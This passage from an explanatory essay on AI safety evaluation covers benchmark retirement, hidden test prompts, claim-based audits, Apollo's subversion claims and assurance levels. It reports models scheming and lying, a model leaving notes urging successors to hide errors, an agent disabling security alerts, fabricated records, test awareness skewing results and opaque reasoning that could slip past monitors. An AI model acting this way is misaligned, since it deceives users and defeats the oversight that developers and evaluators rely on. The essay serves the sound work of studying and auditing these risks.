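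All four models had a failure rate of zero on the extremism prompts, but the rate in real use went from 0.1 per 100,000 to 2.0, then 0.8, then 4.6. On non-violent wrongdoing, the failure rate on the test fell from 7.7 per cent for GPT-5.2 to zero for GPT-5.4. The rate in real use barely moved, from 13.2 to 11.4, so someone who saw only the test would have wrongly thought the problem was nearly solved.

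For violent wrongdoing, the test got the direction wrong all three times. Random guessing would do the same one time in eight. Across the eight categories that remain after excluding extremism, where the test result never changed, guessing would produce at least one such failure about two times in three. The result is a reason to examine the violent wrongdoing prompts, but it is too weak to justify rejecting them.

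When the evaluator replaces old prompts, it needs to run both the old and new versions on the same models. Suppose one model fails 4 per cent of the old prompts and 12 per cent of the new, harder ones, and its successor fails 2 per cent and 9 per cent. The failure rate falls on both versions. If the evaluator had used only the old version for the first model and only the new one for the second, the failure rate would seem to have risen from 4 per cent to 9. Running both versions on at least two models also shows which version's results follow real use more closely.

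The evaluator also needs hidden prompts, a random part of the test that the people training the model never see. If a model fails 2 per cent of 300 known prompts and 8 per cent of 300 hidden ones, the 6-point gap is more than three times its standard error of 1.8 points, so the developer has probably trained the model on the known prompts or something very like them. An outsider who tests a model through the developer's servers leaves a copy of every prompt there, so hidden prompts don't stay hidden forever, and the evaluator needs to replace some of them after each use.

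Last comes a rule for retirement, with its numbers fixed in advance. One possible version is:

- Retire a category if three models in a row get the lowest possible failure rate while the rate in real use changes by a factor of 1.5 or more.
- If the test gets the direction of change wrong three times in a row, write new prompts for that category and run them beside the old ones.
- Retire the known prompts if, for two models in a row, the hidden ones produce more failures by at least twice the standard error.
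- Stop using the whole test to compare models if, for two models in a row, copying the previous model's rates gives a smaller median error.

This rule would have retired the extremism prompts after GPT-5.2 and would now require new prompts for violent wrongdoing. The test as a whole is halfway to retirement. When Williams and colleagues converted its results into forecasts for GPT-5.4, the median error factor across the nine categories was about 1.9, compared with 1.4 for copying GPT-5.2's rates. The simulation would also fail this comparison, with a median error factor of about 1.5.

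Evaluators can still use a retired test to check that old faults haven't come back. The thresholds in this example were set after the results for all four models were known, so only results from later models could show whether the thresholds are any good.

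## Assessing specific claims instead of scores

Even a well-maintained test produces only a score, and readers have to work out what it implies about safety. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan quotes Anthropic's admission that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests somebody built.

An evaluator can start from a falsifiable claim about safety instead of a score. In a claim-based assessment, the evaluator writes down the claim, decides what evidence would refute it, looks for that evidence, and reports a conclusion along with whatever could still make it wrong.

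A single unfiltered channel would refute the claim "Our filters check all traffic for requests about biological weapons," so an evaluator testing it lists every route by which people reach the models and checks the filter logs for each one. At Anthropic, this could have exposed the feedback platforms that ran without filters for about a year. A rater who asked only whether the company had such filters would have recorded that it did.

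In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) proposed that regulation similarly require developers to identify and justify the assumptions behind their tests. Examples include the assumptions that the developer has considered every serious way its model could do harm and that the test tasks are a valid proxy for the real danger. They thought developers could not yet justify many of these assumptions well, a weakness that a score does not show.

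### Apollo's principles and its four claims

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators working inside a developer should try to verify or falsify its safety claims and publicly report the results. The principles cover the risk of scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer to pursue unintended goals. Apollo regards the principles as a minimum and took many of them from independent auditing in other high-stakes industries.

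Apollo warned that embedded evaluation might achieve little if evaluators had too little access or too few resources, or if their findings had little influence on development decisions. Refuting a claim makes nobody safer unless the company then changes something, so it helps if the company says beforehand what it would do if a claim were refuted.

A day later, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) set out four claims that a developer must be able to make confidently to continue developing frontier AI safely. They concern subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the alignment or control of itself or its successors. OpenAI's November announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, lists four similar claims for Apollo to assess, but two of them differ in substance from those in the paper.

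| Subject | Apollo's version, October | OpenAI's version, November |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Training did not encourage subversion | The same |
| Testing | Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards subversion | Strong tests do not elicit subversion |
| Internal use | No model attempted subversion while in use inside the company | The same |
| Detection | Subversive reasoning would be detected | Subversive reasoning would be detectable |

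OpenAI's version of the testing claim is easier to satisfy, because a model that recognised every test could pass them all and still have the tendency. Its version of the detection claim is also easier to satisfy, because subversive reasoning would still count as detectable if the monitor that could spot it were switched off. The changes may be accidental, and Apollo may still test the stricter versions, but readers of Apollo's reports should check which version it confirmed.

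Assessors can test the claim about training by looking for tasks on which a model received more reward for concealing something. If a model's average reward on the same tasks was 0.8 when it hid an error and 0.5 when it admitted one, training encouraged hiding errors, whatever the developer intended. Apollo Research calls this kind of study a training-run assessment. It can cover versions of the model saved during training, the tasks and rewards, and the developer's response to warning signs.

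According to UA.News, OpenAI has published a finding that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions during training that advised its future versions to hide errors and breaches of safety requirements from users. An assessor could check whether the model earned higher rewards when it left such instructions.

One attempt at subversion would refute the claim about internal use. Clean logs support it only if the company's monitors would have detected an attempt, so it depends on the claim about detection.

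Assessors also have to decide what counts as an attempt at subversion. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* mentions an agent that disabled security alerts, apparently because it took a user's instruction not to send Slack messages to include monitoring notifications. A case like this refutes the claim if any weakening of controls counts as subversion, but not if subversion requires a covert aim. Assessors who choose the definition after reading the logs can reach either verdict.

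The detection claim is the easiest to test by experiment. Assessors can insert examples of subversive reasoning into the records that monitors read and count how many the monitors flag. The examples must resemble what models actually write. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*, an article on joint research by OpenAI and Apollo, reports that some models used opaque vocabulary of their own in their written reasoning. A monitor that catches every example in plain English may miss the same reasoning written in that vocabulary.

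Apollo plans to publish one report on the training claim and another on the other three.

### Would the tests reveal deception?

Any large developer might claim that its internal alignment tests would reveal deceptive behaviour. Transluce has agreed to examine a similar claim at OpenAI, in a review due to start in early December 2026. The review's stated purpose is to understand how well the company's internal tests capture behaviours such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking. The steps and figures below illustrate how an assessor could test such a claim, and are not taken from Transluce's plan.

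The assessor first has to make the claim precise enough that evidence could show it to be false. For example, the claim could be "Our tests would flag at least nine in ten kinds of deceptive behaviour before we put a model into use inside the company." If the tests miss clearly more than one kind in ten, the claim is false.

The developer's most likely evidence is a low rate of deception in its own tests. This rate is a proxy, so it can be accurate even if the developer's claim is false. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes the two organisations' joint research on a method of training models not to scheme. According to The Decoder, the organisations measured "covert actions", such as lying or withholding information, because the models were not yet capable of full schemes. After the training, their rate fell from 13.0 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7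 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini.

The training almost eliminated covert actions in these tests, but some of the improvement may have come from models recognising that they were being tested. Covert actions increased when the researchers removed signs of test awareness from a model's written reasoning, and decreased when they added such signs.

The assessor lists the ways the tests could miss deception and looks for evidence on each.

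| Why the tests might miss deception | Evidence that would help decide |
|---|---|
| They cover only kinds that the developer already knows about | Deception in training or real use that no test had flagged |
| The model recognises them | The model's behaviour in closely matched tests and real tasks |
| The grader accepts false accounts | People's own grading of a sample, including answers that passed |
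| The tested set-up differs from the one staff use | A rerun with the tools, instructions and safeguards in actual use |

OpenAI often writes a fixed test after it has found a fault. To find unknown faults, it also uses AI agents that repeatedly vary a task to try to provoke misbehaviour. These agents have caught models fabricating replacement records without telling the user. When such a discovery exposes a gap in the fixed tests, OpenAI writes new ones. The new tests are an improvement, but each gap is also evidence that the earlier set would have missed some faults.

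Models that recognize a test can, unexpectedly, behave worse in it than in real use. OpenAI studied models with high rates of "metagaming", or reasoning about the test itself, and found that they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the test still tended to do better in real use. A test like this can rank models correctly but give the wrong rate for each, so a correct ranking isn't enough to support the claim about deception.

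The assessor can also check the developer's tests by having researchers train models to deceive in specific ways, then seeing whether the tests catch them. If the tests catch all ten planted kinds of deception, the true catch rate could still be as low as 74 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The tests would have to catch 29 out of 29 to support a claim that they catch at least 90 per cent. Even then, planted deception may be cruder than deception that a model develops in training.

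To find more natural cases, the assessor can search old transcripts without using the developer's tests. If the search turns up 20 kinds of deception and the tests had flagged only 14 of them, the claim that the tests catch nine in ten is doubtful, because tests that good would flag 14 or fewer only about 1 per cent of the time. The true catch rate may be lower than 14 in 20, because the search and the tests could both miss the subtlest deception.

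An honest conclusion from these results might read: "The tests caught all 29 planted kinds of deception but only 14 of the 20 kinds we found in past transcripts. The claim is probably false. We examined released models in English, and this conclusion no longer applies once the company changes its tests." A developer could use this finding to decide what to fix, and a reader would know which models it covered.

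Transluce will have documents setting out OpenAI's safety arguments and a large number of past transcripts, and it can use some of its own tools and tests. However, it will review only selected alignment tests. Other tests might catch a kind of deception that these miss, or might be poor even if these work well.

The public report will also leave out OpenAI's internal-only models. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a more complete assessment in early 2027.

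A claim that holds up in testing may still be wrong in other settings. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative outside the settings evaluators tested.

### What a test report needs to contain

Assessors often rely on tests that someone else ran, so they need to know exactly what those tests involved. In its May 2026 playbook, OpenAI recommends that a report on an outside test should include:

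- The claim: whether the test estimates what a model can do, compares models, or checks whether safeguards hold.
- The tasks, in enough detail to show which skills or behaviours they measure.
- The tested system: the model, its reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards.
- The budget: tokens, attempts, time and cost.
- The methods testers used to bring out the model's best performance.
- Validity checks: how testers looked for reward hacking, refusals, leaked questions, faulty tasks and sandbagging, and how confirmed cases changed the result.

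These details can reverse a reader's impression. "The model completed 10 per cent of the hacking tasks" sounds reassuring. If the report adds that each attempt cost $200, the reader can work out that a success costs about $2,000 on average, which many criminals could afford.

STREAM, a reporting standard that researchers proposed in 2025, calls for similar detail in developers' own reports, starting with tests of models' chemical and biological abilities.

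OpenAI's list doesn't include the result that would have changed the conclusion. A company could supply every item and still call any score reassuring, which was Zach Stein-Perlman's complaint about developers' reports in 2025. For a claim-based assessment, a report also needs to state a threshold and the date the testers set it.

Outsiders test OpenAI's models, so the company has an interest in the rules. Some of its advice, such as using stronger harnesses and larger budgets, goes against that interest because it tends to make OpenAI's models look more dangerous. Other advice suits the company better, such as asking evaluators to run at least a baseline test of its models in Codex, its own coding product. OpenAI also warns that testers with too large a budget can overstate how likely or severe a weakness in safeguards is. That is reasonable if the likely attackers have little money, but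 a developer could use the same argument to dismiss an inconvenient result.

The playbook also does not cover how outsiders should evaluate claims about misalignment or what a model tends to do, because OpenAI thinks more work is needed on how the harness affects such tests. It therefore offers little guidance on Apollo's four claims or the claim about deception. A report on those claims would also need to explain how the assessors defined subversion or deception, and how often the model seemed to recognise that it was being tested.

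### Four levels of assurance

Two assessors can confirm the same claim with very different amounts of evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how confident an auditor is in a conclusion. They describe their rough cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Typical work | What a reader can conclude | What could still be wrong | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
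| 1, limited | A few weeks or months on one system, mostly through its ordinary interface | The auditor found no glaring problem in what it examined | The company's statements may be untrue, or its other systems worse | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months with internal documents, sample logs and staff interviews | The auditor checked the sampled practices directly | Problems outside the sample, or sustained concealment | $1 million or more |
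| 3, high | Several years, with authority to examine any system and interview any relevant person | The conclusion is very likely true | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous checks, including of the computer hardware | The conclusion holds even if the company tries hard to cheat | Completely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

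At level 1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, the auditor might report that it had reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure for one model. Neither finding rules out a secret training run, but an auditor at level 3 could rule out a large one by accounting for the company's computing power.

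In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They considered level 3 very difficult at the time and level 4 infeasible.

Apollo's pilot at OpenAI resembles a level 2 audit in several ways, including its length and its use of internal records and conversations with staff. But a level 2 audit also examines a company's broader practices, and Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. The pilot's results may deserve moderate confidence on those four questions without providing moderate assurance about OpenAI as a whole.

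The levels measure an auditor's confidence in its conclusions, not a company's safety. An auditor could conclude at level 3 that a company's safeguards are very poor. A customer who saw "Level 3" in an advertisement might easily mistake it for a good grade, which would make the level another misleading proxy for safety.

Brundage and colleagues also worry that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise. Auditors tend to examine what is easiest to document, so they can be right about that part of a company but wrong about its overall risk. The paper calls this an abstraction error. An auditor might examine the public chatbot while staff use a riskier model internally, or approve a set-up that engineers change the next week. Two components can each be safe but dangerous together. Good security around a public product does little to protect the model if thieves can copy it from a poorly secured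 research server.

To avoid these errors, the paper recommends that auditors examine models, computing hardware and company decision-making together. Auditors would choose their own measures instead of only confirming the company's, and could widen the investigation when they find something. Developers, insurers, investors and philanthropists would pay for separate studies of how good the audits are.

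These proposals partly conflict with the paper's call for a standardised audit process, because any standard process can turn into a checklist. This makes it very important that auditors have the right to depart from the process and explain why.

Lawmakers will also have to decide what audits should assess. From January 2028, an Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). An auditor who checks only compliance could find that a company followed every required procedure without learning whether the procedures work.

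### Depth and comparison

Claim-based assessment gives a developer a new way to steer the result, by influencing which claims outsiders test. If seven of a company's ten main safety claims are true and the company offers the four it is most sure of, assessors will probably confirm all four. If the assessors chose four of the ten at random, the chance that all four were true would be one in six.

Apollo has some protection against this, because it published its four claims before OpenAI announced the pilot. The limits on models and periods still matter, because a claim can be true of the models Apollo examines and false of another that the company is training.

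Assessing specific claims also relies on assessors' judgment where a score would rely on a fixed rule. Apollo's testing claim refers to "strong" evaluations, and two careful experts could disagree about whether a set of tests was strong enough. Writing down the standard in advance reduces such disagreement, but assessors will still meet cases nobody foresaw. A checklist such as the Transparency Index gives more consistent answers, but the questions it covers may matter less.

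The work is slow and expensive. Six people working for four months on Apollo's claims amounts to two person-years of labour. Doing the same at all nine companies in the AI Safety Index would take 18 person-years, and few people in the field are qualified to do it. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues write in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that evaluators of agents also need to examine every step an agent took, not just whether it succeeded. On one hacking benchmark, ExploitBench, several agents cost tens of thousands of dollars each to test, excluding engineers' time.

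Comparing companies is harder still. One assessor might find that a developer's monitors caught 90 per cent of planted attempts at subversion, while another finds no sign of subversion in 50,000 logs at a competitor. Both findings are useful, but nobody could tell from them which company is safer. Cadena 3's *Evaluadores de IA embebidos* reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said evaluators do not yet know how to compare evaluations meaningfully.

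Common reporting rules would make it slightly easier to compare developers. Comparability is one aim of *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a set of principles from Canada's industry department (ISED). It would help more if assessors tested the same claim at every developer, with the same planted examples and threshold. They would have to keep the examples secret from developers. MINT Research reports that Google's researchers described a pilot with AVERI, the auditing institute that Brundage founded, in which Google could not see the evaluator's test prompts. A similar arrangement at several developers could allow a fair comparison without revealing the examples.

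Simple ratings remain useful because they cover many companies at once, including those that would never admit an assessor. In its July 2026 Safety Index, for example, the Future of Life Institute reported that Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth while xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh. The grades are imprecise, but they give a customer choosing between suppliers a rough comparison, which one detailed investigation at OpenAI can't provide. A rating can also help assessors decide where to look. If a company answers every question about its public products and none about internal use, assessors could start with internal use.

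Raters could add to their tables which of each company's claims outsiders had tested, at what level of assurance, and whether the evidence supported or refuted them. If raters awarded a point for every confirmed claim, companies would offer many easy ones. Raters could instead choose the same few claims for every company, so that readers could see which companies had let outsiders test each claim and which had refused.
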